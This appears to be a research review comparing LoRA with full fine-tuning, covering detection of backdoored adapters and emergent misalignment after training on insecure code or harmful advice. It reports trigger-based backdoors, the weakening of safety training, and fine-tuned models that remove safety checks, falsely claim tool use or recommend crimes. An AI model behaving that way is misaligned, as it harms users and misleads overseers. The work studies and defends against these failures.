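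The prediction was within a factor of two for 82% of the matrices, only modestly better than the rough rule's 71%. Using each adapter's own median as the prediction for all its matrices gave 83%, although this requires running the scans first. The theory did better at identifying which matrices already had an intruder at the adapter's trained strength. Given one matrix with an intruder and one without, it ranked them correctly about 89% of the time. It worked about as well on six adapters that other people had trained. Real intruders appeared at somewhat lower strengths than predicted, usually by a factor of 1.2 to 1.5.

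The theory explains why full fine-tuning produces almost no intruders. Full fine-tuning spreads its update over so many directions that the strongest new direction was 100 to 200 times weaker than the threshold in both models that Xie and Alanwar fully fine-tuned. LoRA puts a comparable amount of change into at most r directions, and some of these exceed the threshold. Xie and Alanwar also built artificial updates of equal size for about 24 of Qwen's matrices. An update concentrated in one random direction produced an intruder in every matrix at the predicted strength, while one spread over 16 random directions needed about three times the strength. An update along the matrix's own leading directions never produced an intruder.

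Whether a LoRA run crosses the threshold depends heavily on the base model and the learning rate. With the same rank-256 recipe on maths data, 91% of Mistral-7B's matrices had an intruder, compared with 8 to 17% for the Qwen and Llama models and none for OLMo-2. Mistral's share rose from 0% at a learning rate of 0.000025 to 27% at 0.0001, 91% at 0.0002 and 100% at 0.0008. The intruder count therefore mostly reflects how strong the run was for that model.

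The damage also depends on which matrices change. Xie and Alanwar doubled the strength of the Mistral adapter in only the matrices predicted to be above their thresholds, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 4.9 to 9,340. The same amount of change in the other matrices raised it only to 39. The gap was much smaller for Qwen and Llama, where changes above the threshold did about 1.5 times as much damage. Lowering the overall strength seems to matter more for preventing forgetting than targeting particular matrices. Capping alpha separately for each matrix reduced Mistral's forgetting by 62%, but a uniform cut in alpha did about as well and halving the learning rate did slightly better. Neither remedy hurt performance on the maths task.

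### Can a search of the weights tell tampering from LoRA?

Some safety researchers inspect a model's weights to find out whether someone has tampered with it. They often look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. Inspecting the weights is useful because the researchers don't need to know the trigger.

Intruder dimensions would be a poor sign of tampering. The Mistral adapter with intruders in 91% of its matrices had learned only school maths, while a backdoor installed by full fine-tuning would probably leave almost no intruders. A low-rank update is equally uninformative. Subtracting the base model from a merged LoRA model gives an update of rank r or less, but this shows only that the model was trained with LoRA, as many harmless models are.

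Detectors built for adapters avoid the simplest version of this mistake by comparing adapters with adapters, so they cannot succeed just by recognising LoRA. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) calculated five statistics, including the largest singular value and its share of the total, for each of four attention matrices. For each of three models, they trained a simple classifier on 400 harmless and 100 backdoored adapters, and it correctly sorted all 100 test adapters.

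The statistics still depend on the training method and its settings. Backdoored adapters had more concentrated singular values, and a fully fine-tuned update is much less concentrated than a typical LoRA update. The main tests used rank 16 in a single layer, and the benchmark contained no fully fine-tuned models, so the classifier might miss a backdoor installed with full fine-tuning. The same concern applies to two similar detectors. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports perfect separation using the size of the update, which also grows with training strength, and *Z-PEFT* (2026) relies on leading singular values and their concentration.

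Another approach has detected backdoors installed by either method. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) take the top 20 singular vectors of the update to each of two matrices per layer. They record how strongly the model's activations normally line up with these vectors, and flag any prompt whose activations fall outside that range. At a false-alarm rate below 1%, this flagged 100% of triggered responses for four of five LoRA backdoors and 67% for the fifth, whose trigger words were common in the ordinary prompts used for calibration. For backdoors installed by full fine-tuning, it flagged 93 to 100%. A backdoor can therefore show up in a few leading directions even when the whole update has hundreds. The method needs the base model, because detection from the fine-tuned weights alone was perfect for some models but close to chance for others.

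Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) come closest to a direct test in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. They trained a model with 4 billion weights to comply with harmful requests whenever the prompt contained the word "BadMagic", once with LoRA and once with full fine-tuning. For each method, they also trained a control model on the same prompts to always refuse the harmful requests. They then translated the leading singular vectors of each update into words and checked how highly words such as "unethical" ranked.

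With LoRA, these words ranked as highly for the control as for the backdoored model. With full fine-tuning, they ranked only slightly higher for the backdoored model. In both cases the weights showed that training had involved refusals, but not that a trigger existed. Full fine-tuning also produced a stronger backdoor. The fully fine-tuned model complied with 95% of harmful requests with the trigger and 0% without it, compared with 73% and 5% for LoRA. The difference in rankings could therefore come from training strength.

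Petrowitsch and colleagues compared backdoored models with controls trained by the same method. Nobody appears to have published the crossed test, which would check whether a detector calibrated on adapters can distinguish harmless LoRA models from backdoored, fully fine-tuned ones. If the detector flagged the harmless LoRA models instead, it would be detecting the training method rather than the backdoor.

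## Do variants of LoRA change what is learned?

LoRA, introduced by Hu and colleagues in 2021, now has many modified versions. Hugging Face's training library supports 71 methods for training a small part of a model, according to *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026), and switching between them often means changing one setting. A safety paper and its replication may therefore use different versions.

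A variant might learn the task faster, arrive at different weights, or change how the model behaves on prompts unlike its training data. Papers that propose a variant usually report only speed and task scores, whereas safety experiments mostly concern behaviour outside the training data.

### Variants with a different starting point

Instead of starting with a random A and a zero B, PiSSA moves part of the original matrix into the adapter. As *PiSSA* (2024) describes, the trainer computes the SVD of W, starts the adapter from the r strongest pieces and freezes the remainder. With a scaling factor of 1, this gives

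B₀A₀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

weights during training = (W − B₀A₀) + BA

Column i of B₀ is √σᵢuᵢ and row i of A₀ is √σᵢvᵢᵀ. Before the first step, BA equals B₀A₀, so the frozen weights and BA add up to W and the model is unchanged. Neither matrix is zero, so both are updated from the first step.

Three other variants differ in where the starting adapter comes from:

- MiLoRA uses the r weakest pieces of W. The idea is that pretraining made little use of these directions, so changing them should do less damage.
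- OLoRA uses a QR decomposition, which writes W as a matrix whose columns have length 1 and are at right angles, times a triangular matrix.
- LoRA-GA uses the leading singular vectors of the first full gradient on the new data, so that LoRA's first step resembles that of full fine-tuning. Goel's result, that starting A along the gradient removed the need for a higher learning rate, suggests why this could help.

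Starting from a nonzero adapter also raises the limit on the update's rank. The update is BA − B₀A₀, the difference between two rank-r matrices, so a rank-16 PiSSA adapter can produce an update of rank 32.

### Variants with a different form

DoRA trains the length and the direction of each row of the weight matrix separately:

new weights = m × (W + γBA) / ‖W + γBA‖

The division scales every row to length 1, and m holds one trained length per row, initially the length of that row in W. Suppose a row of W is (3, 4), with length 5, and γBA adds (1, 0). LoRA would give (4, 4), which has a new direction and a length of 5.66. If training leaves m unchanged, DoRA keeps the new direction but restores the length to 5, giving (3.54, 3.54). *Lost in Reordering* (2026) gives the usual argument for this design, that LoRA's single added term restricts the optimiser by tying length and direction together.

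With DoRA, the update can have full rank even if BA has rank 1, because rescaling the rows changes all of W. DoRA therefore doesn't count as a low-rank method in an experiment on whether low rank causes a side effect.

AdaLoRA keeps LoRA's form but prunes the directions that seem least important during training, so some matrices end up with a higher rank than others. VeRA freezes A and B as well as W. A and B are random matrices shared by all layers, and each layer trains only two vectors that rescale the results. For a 4096 × 4096 matrix at rank 16, VeRA trains 4,112 numbers and LoRA trains 131,072.

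### Do the variants learn the task better?

The original papers provide thin evidence. Li, Lu and Liu reviewed 64 papers behind the methods in Hugging Face's library. Only nine clearly reported repeated training runs for both the new method and its main baseline, and how much those runs varied. Only seven clearly reported choosing each method's learning rate from at least three candidates using separate validation data. When Lee and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each method, LoRA and its variants reached similar peak scores.

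Li, Lu and Liu then ran their own comparison of LoRA, DoRA, PiSSA, MiLoRA and two methods that multiply W by a nearly orthogonal matrix. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 maths or coding examples. They tuned the learning rate for each method, kept the number of trained parameters about the same and used three seeds. At the largest adapter size, the four LoRA-type methods scored 83.1 to 83.7% on school maths problems with Qwen and 70.3 to 72.0% with Llama. Those gaps are small, since the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 1.2 points.

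DoRA had a higher average task score than LoRA in 10 of 14 comparisons, which included image generation, but mostly by small margins. These scores were measured at the end of training, so a variant could still reach a similar score in fewer steps. In a short safety experiment, a faster method would learn more before training stopped.

### Do they arrive at different weights?

Two models with the same score can store what they learned in different places. To find out where, Li, Lu and Liu sorted the singular components of each trained matrix into dominant, intermediate and trailing groups. They restored the original singular vectors in one group at a time, kept the trained vectors in the others, and remeasured the maths score.

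Restoring the dominant group lowered PiSSA's accuracy by 87 percentage points on Qwen and 71 on Llama, nearly all the accuracy it had. Restoring either of the other groups barely reduced it. PiSSA's learning was therefore in the strong directions where its adapter started. Restoring the dominant group lowered LoRA's accuracy by 1 point on Qwen but 27 on Llama, so where LoRA stores a skill depends on the model.

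The variants also produce intruder dimensions, the strong new directions that resemble none of the original ones. Shuttleworth and colleagues found them after training RoBERTa on MNLI with AdaLoRA, LoRA+ (which trains B faster than A), PiSSA or VeRA. PiSSA produced many, which they attribute to its design, since it modifies the singular vectors directly. At rank 64, the variants tended to produce very few.

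This result shows that intruder dimensions are not specific to standard LoRA. It can't be used to rank the variants, because each one ran at its default settings on one small model and one task, and the number of intruder dimensions depends heavily on training strength.

### Do they forget different amounts?

Quercia, Bangun and colleagues (2026), in *Least but not Last*, generalised PiSSA and MiLoRA by starting the adapter from any block of r consecutive singular components. They fine-tuned ViT-B, an image classifier pretrained on ImageNet photos, on eleven smaller image datasets for up to 200 epochs at rank 32, with four runs each. They measured forgetting as the drop in ImageNet accuracy. The averages below cover nine of the datasets, excluding dog breeds and aircraft.

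| Method | Accuracy on the new dataset | Forgetting, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 91.1% | 7.6 |
| LoRA | 90.8% | 9.7 |
| DoRA | 90.8% | 9.8 |
| OLoRA | 90.1% | 36.9 |
| PiSSA (strongest components) | 91.0% | 7.1 |
| Block starting at component 256 of 768 | 91.3% | 2.8 |
| MiLoRA (weakest components) | 91.1% | 3.9 |

Accuracy varied by little more than a point across the methods, but forgetting varied more than tenfold. The middle block matched full fine-tuning's accuracy with well under half the forgetting. LoRA forgot more than full fine-tuning, the opposite of what Biderman and colleagues found on code. One caveat is that all the methods used the same learning rate, 0.00002. That rate doesn't fully explain OLoRA's poor result, because OLoRA also forgot more than 30 points on average at both a higher and a lower rate.

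Quercia and colleagues explain the advantage of the middle block by looking at how the original components changed. Freezing the components outside the block does not fully protect them, because A and B rotate during training and disturb neighbouring components. Training the first or last 32 components disturbed the strongest component more than training a middle block.

They also trained Llama-2-7B on maths, at rank 128. At its usual learning rate of 0.00002, PiSSA averaged 39.5% on two maths tests. At a much higher rate, its average fell to 21.3% because training became unstable in some runs, while the middle blocks reached about 43%. PiSSA and MiLoRA each did better than the other under their own recipe. These language experiments included neither plain LoRA nor full fine-tuning.

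The tuned comparison by Li, Lu and Liu is a better guide for language models, and PiSSA did worse in it. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B after coding training. Forgetting is the rise in loss on Wikipedia text, multiplied by 1,000, and each of the two task scores is the share of problems solved in a programming benchmark.

| Method | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 31.7% | 50.8% | 0 |
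| LoRA | 37.0% | 54.8% | 10.7 |
| DoRA | 37.8% | 56.1% | 13.5 |
| MiLoRA | 37.8% | 54.1% | 22.6 |
| PiSSA | 40.5% | 53.9% | 43.0 |

PiSSA forgot four times as much as LoRA. Tuning doesn't explain this, since PiSSA also forgot the most when all six methods used the same learning rate and adapter size. In the image experiments, however, PiSSA forgot less than LoRA. The two studies differ in model type, training length and measure of forgetting, and nobody has determined which of these differences reverses the result.

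The studies agree that damage to the strongest directions matters most. Li, Lu and Liu found that restoring the dominant components reduced forgetting more than restoring either of the other two groups, for every method. This included MiLoRA, which starts from the weakest components.

### Do they weaken safety training differently?

Li, Si and colleagues (2025) compared three methods directly in *SaLoRA*. They trained four chat models for one epoch on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions with answers, then sent them harmful requests and used a judge model, Llama Guard, to label the responses. Each cell gives the share of unsafe responses at rank 16, then at rank 32.

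| Model | Before | LoRA | DoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat-7B | 0.0% | 23.7%, 31.7% | 23.7%, 25.3% | 31.7%, 35.7% |
| Llama-2-chat-13B | 0.0% | 15.7%, 13.8% | 18.8%, 16.7% | 17.4%, 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% | 11.7%, 8.7% | 10.1%, 9.4% | 13.8%, 14.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 47.8% | 82.5%, 71.7% | 64.5%, 66.7% | 83.3%, 86.9% |

LoRA, DoRA and PiSSA all weakened safety training in every model. PiSSA weakened it more than LoRA in all eight comparisons, while DoRA weakened it less than LoRA in four, more in three and equally in one. Most of these gaps could be due to chance. The rates move in steps of about 0.7 points, which implies a test of roughly 140 requests, so two models with rates near 20% would need to differ by about 9 points to rule out chance. Only two gaps, both on Mistral, are clearly larger than that.

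PiSSA's consistent disadvantage may also come from stronger training. All the methods used a learning rate of 0.0002, and PiSSA's adapter learns from the first step. After training on commonsense questions, PiSSA was more accurate than LoRA at all three ranks tested, and it gave more unsafe responses at two of them.

The same paper shows that a variant designed to affect refusals can change them a great deal. SaLoRA multiplies the adapter's output by a fixed matrix, I − UUᵀ, where U holds 32 main directions of the layer's own output on about 300 harmful requests with safe answers, so the adapter cannot change the output along those directions. After the same Alpaca training with SaLoRA, the three Llama models gave unsafe responses to 1.4 to 4.4% of requests. However, Li, Si and colleagues built the matrix from 70% of a benchmark and tested on the other 30%, so the protection may be weaker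 for harmful requests of a different kind.

Nobody appears to have tested MiLoRA, OLoRA, LoRA-GA, AdaLoRA or VeRA on refusals or harmful compliance. Nobody appears to have tested any of the seven variants on emergent misalignment. Li, Si and colleagues did not include full fine-tuning, so their results don't show which variant comes closest to it.

### When a paper and its replication use different variants

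Some LoRA variants differ from standard LoRA only in their settings. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), a study of emergent misalignment, trained rank-stabilised adapters with r = 32 and alpha = 64. A replication with standard LoRA at the same alpha would scale the adapter's update much less, but raising alpha to about 362 would reproduce the original run. LoRA+ is just as easy to match by using the same separate learning rates for A and B.

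No such conversion exists for PiSSA, MiLoRA, OLoRA, LoRA-GA, DoRA, AdaLoRA or VeRA. If both teams tuned their learning rates, LoRA, DoRA, PiSSA and MiLoRA should reach similar scores on the trained task, usually within a few points. But they may differ in how much the model forgets, how much of its refusal behavior it loses, and how strongly it trains at the same learning rate.

If a side effect appears under both variants, that is good evidence that it doesn't depend on the details of either. It is weaker evidence that the side effect would appear under full fine-tuning, since both variants train only a small adapter. If the side effect appears under only one variant, the cause could be the variant, the training strength or the random seed. The replicating team can separate these by training both variants in its own code, with the same search over learning rates and several seeds for each.

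## Does narrow harmful training spread further under LoRA?

When trained on insecure code, one 32-billion-parameter model gave about ten times as many misaligned answers with LoRA as with full fine-tuning. But full fine-tuning also spreads misbehaviour readily when the training data is bad medical advice, and it did so in GPT-4o with insecure code too.

*Open problems in emergent misalignment* raises this question because the original emergent misalignment experiments used LoRA to train all of their open models. In a reply, one reader predicted that a model trained at a higher rank would be more likely to learn the specific task of writing insecure code and less likely to learn to behave badly in general. The same reader had already found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers only a third as often as the 32-billion-parameter one.

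### Misalignment at eighteen LoRA ranks

Cundy tested a similar idea in June 2025 on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, the open model that the discoverers had used. Cundy expected misalignment to peak at middle ranks, since a very small adapter would learn little and a very large one would behave like full fine-tuning. The experiment covered 18 ranks from 2 to 512, with three seeds at each.

The loss on unseen insecure code fell steadily as the LoRA rank rose, so larger adapters learned the task better. Misalignment was low at small ranks, peaked at about 2% near rank 50, and fell at higher ranks.

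That matches the prediction, but the evidence is weak. Most of the effect came from two of the eight questions, one granting the model a wish and one about making money quickly. Most of the others produced little or no misalignment at any rank, and the questions about gender roles and about a user who has had enough of her husband followed different patterns. Misalignment also stayed significantly above zero at the highest ranks, where Cundy expected it to vanish.

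For the five ranks above 192, Cundy had to use 4-bit quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory. Quantisation cannot explain the whole decline, which began well below rank 192, but it makes the results at those five ranks harder to interpret. A blog post, *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)*, describes training the same model in 4-bit at rank 32, with Betley et al.'s alpha and learning rate. The model collapsed into answering in code and did not become emergently misaligned. The post includes no run without quantisation, so quantisation may not be the cause.

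Cundy's high-rank LoRA runs are also a poor substitute for full fine-tuning, because LoRA updates often use far fewer directions than their rank allows. Full fine-tuning did not fit into memory.

### LoRA against full fine-tuning on insecure code

Drake and Eberstadt ran the missing comparison between LoRA and full fine-tuning in 2026. They chose the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B because the base version of the Coder model tends to answer everything in code, which the usual scoring cannot handle. They used both the base model, which only predicts text, and the instruct model, which also follows instructions. They trained each on the discoverers' 6,000 insecure-code examples or, as a control, on secure answers to the same requests. Each combination had four seeds, with 800 answers per seed.

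| Starting model | Method | Misaligned share of all answers | Difference from the secure-code control, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct | LoRA, rank 32 | 3.4% | 3.31 (0.84 to 6.28) |
| Instruct | Full fine-tuning | 0.3% | 0.16 (−0.06 to 0.47) |
| Base | LoRA, rank 32 | 1.8% | 1.41 (0.47 to 2.78) |
| Base | Full fine-tuning | 0.1% | −0.03 (−0.28 to 0.16) |

The instruct model gave about 109 misaligned answers in 3,200 with LoRA and 11 with full fine-tuning. The gap also appears in the base model, so it does not depend on earlier instruction training.

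The rate of misaligned answers stayed near zero for every full fine-tuning seed but varied more across LoRA seeds. One LoRA seed produced a model with a single misaligned answer among 251 coherent prose answers, so a researcher who trained only that model would have seen no difference between the methods.

Drake and Eberstadt tested one full fine-tuning run at eight points during training to check whether the model became misaligned early on and later training then removed the misbehaviour. The misalignment rate peaked at 0.75% of all answers at step 11, when most answers were still prose. The secure-code control gave 0.88% at the same step. The tests showed no temporary rise in misalignment.

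They also fully fine-tuned the Coder model, the experiment that comes closest to answering the discoverers' question. The resulting model often answered in code, so few of its answers could be counted. With ordinary prompts, 1 of 142 coherent prose answers was misaligned. When they fine-tuned the same model with LoRA, 6.6% of its coherent answers were misaligned, equivalent to about nine in 142. Asking the fully fine-tuned model to reason step by step made it answer mostly in prose, and 4 of 243 answers were misaligned.

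### Were the two runs equally strong?

In Drake and Eberstadt's comparison, full fine-tuning was probably the stronger run, judging by how far it moved the model's internal activations. It also damaged coherence more. Only 59% of answers were coherent in one full fine-tuning run, compared with 92% in a rank-32 LoRA run. The table's rates are percentages of all answers, so incoherent answers lower them, but this explains very little of the gap between the two methods. The rate for that full fine-tuning run was 0.1% of all answers, and it rises only to 0.2% when incoherent answers are excluded.

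The fully fine-tuned model's higher score for insecure code is only weak evidence that it learned the narrow task better. By the end of training, a model fully fine-tuned to write secure code scored 9.7%, almost the same as the insecure-code model's 10.8%, so the score probably rises whenever a model writes more code of any kind. The judge's average security rating for the code separates the two models only slightly, at 37 for the secure-code model and 32 for the insecure-code model.

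The gap holds when the denominator changes, at every checkpoint of full fine-tuning, and across full fine-tuning learning rates. Nobody has shown that it holds at other LoRA learning rates. A stronger LoRA run could produce either more misalignment or a model that answers mostly in code.

The eight questions may also miss some of what full fine-tuning changed. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that cheat on the tests meant to check them. The model scored 0% for misalignment on their main questions, but it more often claimed to have used tools it did not have, removed safety checks that got in the way of its goal, and invented facts about events after its training data ended.

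In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, LoRA models that had learned to give harmful answers misbehaved most on the kind of request they were trained on, such as giving advice or tutoring. Changing the topic, for example from medicine to finance, made less difference. None of the eight questions requires writing code, so a model that misbehaves only on programming tasks could pass them all.

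### Two rank curves that disagree

Drake and Eberstadt also trained LoRA at four ranks on insecure code. Each row below comes from one seed and 800 answers, except that the middle figure for full fine-tuning is the highest from the wider search over learning rates and epochs.

| Method | Misaligned share of all answers | Misaligned share of coherent prose answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
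| LoRA, rank 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 79% |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 86% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 92% |
| LoRA, rank 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 93% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.1% | at most 1.6% | 59% |

In this experiment, the smallest adapter spread misbehaviour most, and each increase in rank reduced the spread. In Cundy's runs, the smallest adapters spread it least, and the spread rose between rank 8 and about rank 50 before falling at higher ranks. The choice of ranks does not explain the difference, since both experiments included ranks 8, 32 and 64.

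One possible reason is the choice of model, since Cundy used the Coder version, which had already had extensive extra training on code. The shape of the curve does depend on the model. When Drake and Eberstadt repeated their experiment at the same four ranks on the 7- and 14-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5, the rate stayed at or below about 2% at every rank, with no peak at rank 1.

The prompt format may matter too. Drake and Eberstadt trained and tested with a plain-text format that lacks the usual chat markers. When they tested a LoRA model in its usual chat format, the rate fell from 4.8% to 2.1%, close to the peak that Cundy measured with the discoverers' code. The format could also change how the rate varies with rank, but nobody has repeated the rank comparison in both formats.

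Differences in how answers were counted seem less important. Drake and Eberstadt saw the same decline whether they calculated the rate over all answers or only over coherent prose. The coherence filter tended to remove the code answers of Cundy's lower-loss models, so it could exaggerate the decline at high ranks. It would not explain the low rate at the smallest ranks, where the models had picked up the least coding behaviour.

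Noise could explain much of the disagreement. Drake and Eberstadt used one seed per rank. Sampling error alone gives their rank-one rate a range of about 8.5 to 12.7%, which is far from the rate at rank 64. But their results also varied between training runs, with a rank-32 rate of 5.1% in this series and an average of 3.4% over four seeds. Cundy used three seeds per rank, but the rate peaked at only 2%, and most of that came from two questions.

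The two curves also don't cleanly isolate the effect of rank. If alpha stays at 64 while the rank changes, the discoverers' rank-stabilised scaling makes a rank-64 run start eight times as strongly as a rank-one run, and a rank-512 run 16 times as strongly as a rank-2 run. The low rates that Cundy found at the smallest ranks might partly reflect weak training, and the decline in both curves at high ranks might partly reflect strong training. Training both models at the same ranks, with several seeds and the learning rate tuned at each rank, would help separate the effect of rank from that of training strength.

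### Harmful advice spreads under full fine-tuning

Insecure code is unusual training data because the answers look like ordinary programming help and never mention the flaw. Drake and Eberstadt also fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on visibly harmful text, such as health advice that would injure someone who followed it. They had a judge score how openly harmful each dataset was. The rates below are averages over the base and instruct models, with one seed each.

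| Training data, with full fine-tuning | How openly harmful (rating) | Misaligned share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
| Extreme sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% |

Training on good medical advice produced a misbehaviour rate of about 1%, so medical training alone does not cause the effect. After training on bad medical advice, misbehaviour appeared on all eight questions. Full fine-tuning therefore does not protect a model from emergent misalignment in general. Of the three kinds of advice, sports advice was rated the most openly harmful but produced the lowest rate of misbehaviour.

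Bad medical advice had just as strong an effect on the 7-billion-weight model, where three full fine-tuning runs averaged 24%. Insecure code barely affected that model even with LoRA, so the training data can matter far more than the model's size.

Drake and Eberstadt did not train adapters on the medical data, so their results do not show whether LoRA would have spread that misbehaviour further. They predict that misbehaviour from training on bad medical advice should spread under any method. LoRA can spread it, since in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, adapters trained on reckless medical advice made all 12 open models significantly more misaligned. But that study had no full fine-tuning runs and used a different test, so its rates cannot be compared with Drake and Eberstadt's.

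An appendix to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, a 2026 paper by Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues, compares the two methods directly. According to Drake and Eberstadt, the comparison used 14-billion-weight models and openly harmful text. It therefore doesn't cover the insecure-code data or the model size at which the large gap appeared. An earlier paper by the same group showed that full fine-tuning on harmful text can cause emergent misalignment in models of up to 14 billion weights.

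### GPT-4o: insecure code spreads under full fine-tuning

The clearest counterexample to the Qwen result comes from Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, who fully fine-tuned GPT-4o on datasets of 6,000 examples each. Besides insecure code, they used wrong answers in eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and maths. They wrote an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong set of answers for each area, and trained three seeds per dataset.

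Every dataset with incorrect responses made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and none of the correct ones did. For example, a model trained to give bad car-maintenance advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and insecure code caused less than any kind of bad advice. The results were much the same for a version of GPT-4o without safety training.

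Wang and colleagues then mixed wrong answers with correct ones, keeping the total at 6,000 examples. For health advice, 25% wrong answers were enough to cause mild misalignment, while code required 75%. Advice had a much stronger effect than code in the Qwen results too, but insecure code still clearly affected GPT-4o and had almost no effect on the fully fine-tuned Qwen models.

The scoring is unlikely to explain this difference. Wang and colleagues used 44 questions and a stricter judge, which counted only malicious, illegal or unethical answers. They sampled another answer whenever the model refused or gave an incoherent, off-topic or absurd one, so answering in code did not lower a model's rate of harmful answers, whereas it does lower a rate per 100 answers. But when Drake and Eberstadt counted only coherent prose, the closest match to Wang and colleagues' method, full fine-tuning still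 reached at most 1.6%. The models themselves probably respond differently, and it is hard to find out why because GPT-4o's size and architecture are not public.

It is also unclear which method produced the original GPT-4o result. The discoverers ruled out full fine-tuning, but *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) describes the same public OpenAI service as full-weight fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues say they trained every weight, but they ran their experiments inside OpenAI, and the public service may work differently. Their results are therefore better evidence about full fine-tuning than the discoverers' are.

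Costa and Vicente roughly compare GPT models trained through the service with Qwen models they trained with rank-32 LoRA. They used the discoverers' code datasets, asked each of the eight questions 30 times, and averaged the judge's alignment scores from 0 to 100. This average measures how aligned the answers are overall, not how often they are misaligned.

| Model | Training | Before | After secure code | After insecure code | Gap between the last two |
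|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI's service | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's service | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 | 28.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | LoRA, rank 32 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | LoRA, rank 32 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 | 30.0 |

The gap was largest for GPT-4.1, but GPT-4o's gap was between those of the two Qwen models. Both Qwen models also lost some alignment after training on secure code, but the GPT models did not. These figures don't separate the effect of LoRA from that of the model, because no model in the table was trained with both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

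The damage looks similarly easy to reverse with further training under both methods. Wang and colleagues restored GPT-4o after full fine-tuning on insecure code by training it on about 120 examples of secure code. Correct health advice worked almost as well, leaving 0.5% of answers misaligned. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, LoRA training on almost any kind of harmless data also brought misalignment close to zero, whatever data had caused it.

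### Model size and the length of training

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion weights, all trained using LoRA with rank 32 and an alpha of 64. Joel Schreiber and Ariel Goldstein trained each model on 5,400 examples of secure or insecure code, then asked it to complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. A judge model scored each completion from 0 to 10. Schreiber and Goldstein called a model misaligned if its insecure-code version scored significantly worse than its secure-code version.

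Only DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights, and Qwen3-235B met that test with both seeds. DeepSeek's score fell by 3.06 points with one seed and 4.42 with the other, and Qwen's fell by 1.02 and 1.21. Across the 12 open models and GPT-4o, larger models tended to lose more alignment, with a correlation of 0.67. On medical data the correlation was 0.90.

These correlations depend heavily on a few very large models, and size is confounded with model family. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct did not become misaligned with either seed, and the discoverers had also seen no effect in brief tests on it. A commenter on their post who used rank-32 LoRA got one strikingly misaligned answer, then none that bad in 1,000 more attempts at the same question. But the Llama-3.1-70B base model became misaligned with one of two seeds.

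The smaller models may also have had too little training to show the effect. Each run lasted only 43 steps because the batches held 128 examples, while Drake and Eberstadt's runs took more than 400 steps. This may partly explain why a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 instruct model did not show the effect, although Qwen2.5-32B had become misaligned under LoRA. The two models are also from different generations, so the comparison is loose.

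Schreiber and Goldstein saved the models every few steps to see when the misalignment began. Seven runs had become misaligned by the end. For each, they found the latest checkpoint that was not significantly worse than the secure-code control. By that checkpoint, the models had learned 93% of the insecure-code task on average, with at least 90% in five runs and 75% and 87% in the other two. For DeepSeek-V3.1, that checkpoint came after only 8 of 40 steps. They conclude that emergent misalignment comes from training past the point where the model has learned the task, and that stopping early can avoid it.

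A checkpoint that is "not significantly worse" may still be somewhat worse, since a small loss of alignment is hard to detect in 720 answers. Stopping early also failed on medical data, where misalignment appeared after the model had learned about 39% of the task on average, and no run could keep 90% of the task without it. GPT-4o was instead trained at 0.03 times the default learning rate, because OpenAI's service does not let users save checkpoints partway through training. This removed about three quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the task performance.

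If misalignment under LoRA tends to appear late in training, the gap between the two methods may depend on when training stops. Drake and Eberstadt tracked misalignment throughout training only for full fine-tuning, where it stayed near zero, and measured LoRA at the end of its single epoch. A LoRA run that stopped earlier might have matched full fine-tuning, and one that continued for three epochs might have been much more misaligned. Checkpoints from both runs would show how much the 3.4% for LoRA and the 0.3% for full fine-tuning depend on the stopping point.

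## Why would a limit on rank make misbehaviour spread?

In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on insecure code made it broadly misaligned under LoRA but hardly at all under full fine-tuning. One explanation is that a low-rank update has too few degrees of freedom to build a new, narrow skill, so training strengthens a trait the model already represents. A general readiness to do harm makes insecure code a little more likely, and also makes harmful answers to unrelated questions more likely.

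### The limited-capacity hypothesis

In June 2025, after a reading-group discussion at the research organisation FAR.AI, Cundy proposed that LoRA can create few task-specific features, so it amplifies existing high-level ones and in effect changes the model's personality. Cundy called this "method-acting". Drake and Eberstadt gave their own version in 2026, adding that full fine-tuning has enough freedom to build a dedicated mechanism for the narrow task without having to change the model's personality.

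Cundy's version predicts the most misbehaviour at middle ranks, while Drake and Eberstadt's predicts the most at the lowest rank. Each version fits its own rank experiment but not the other's.

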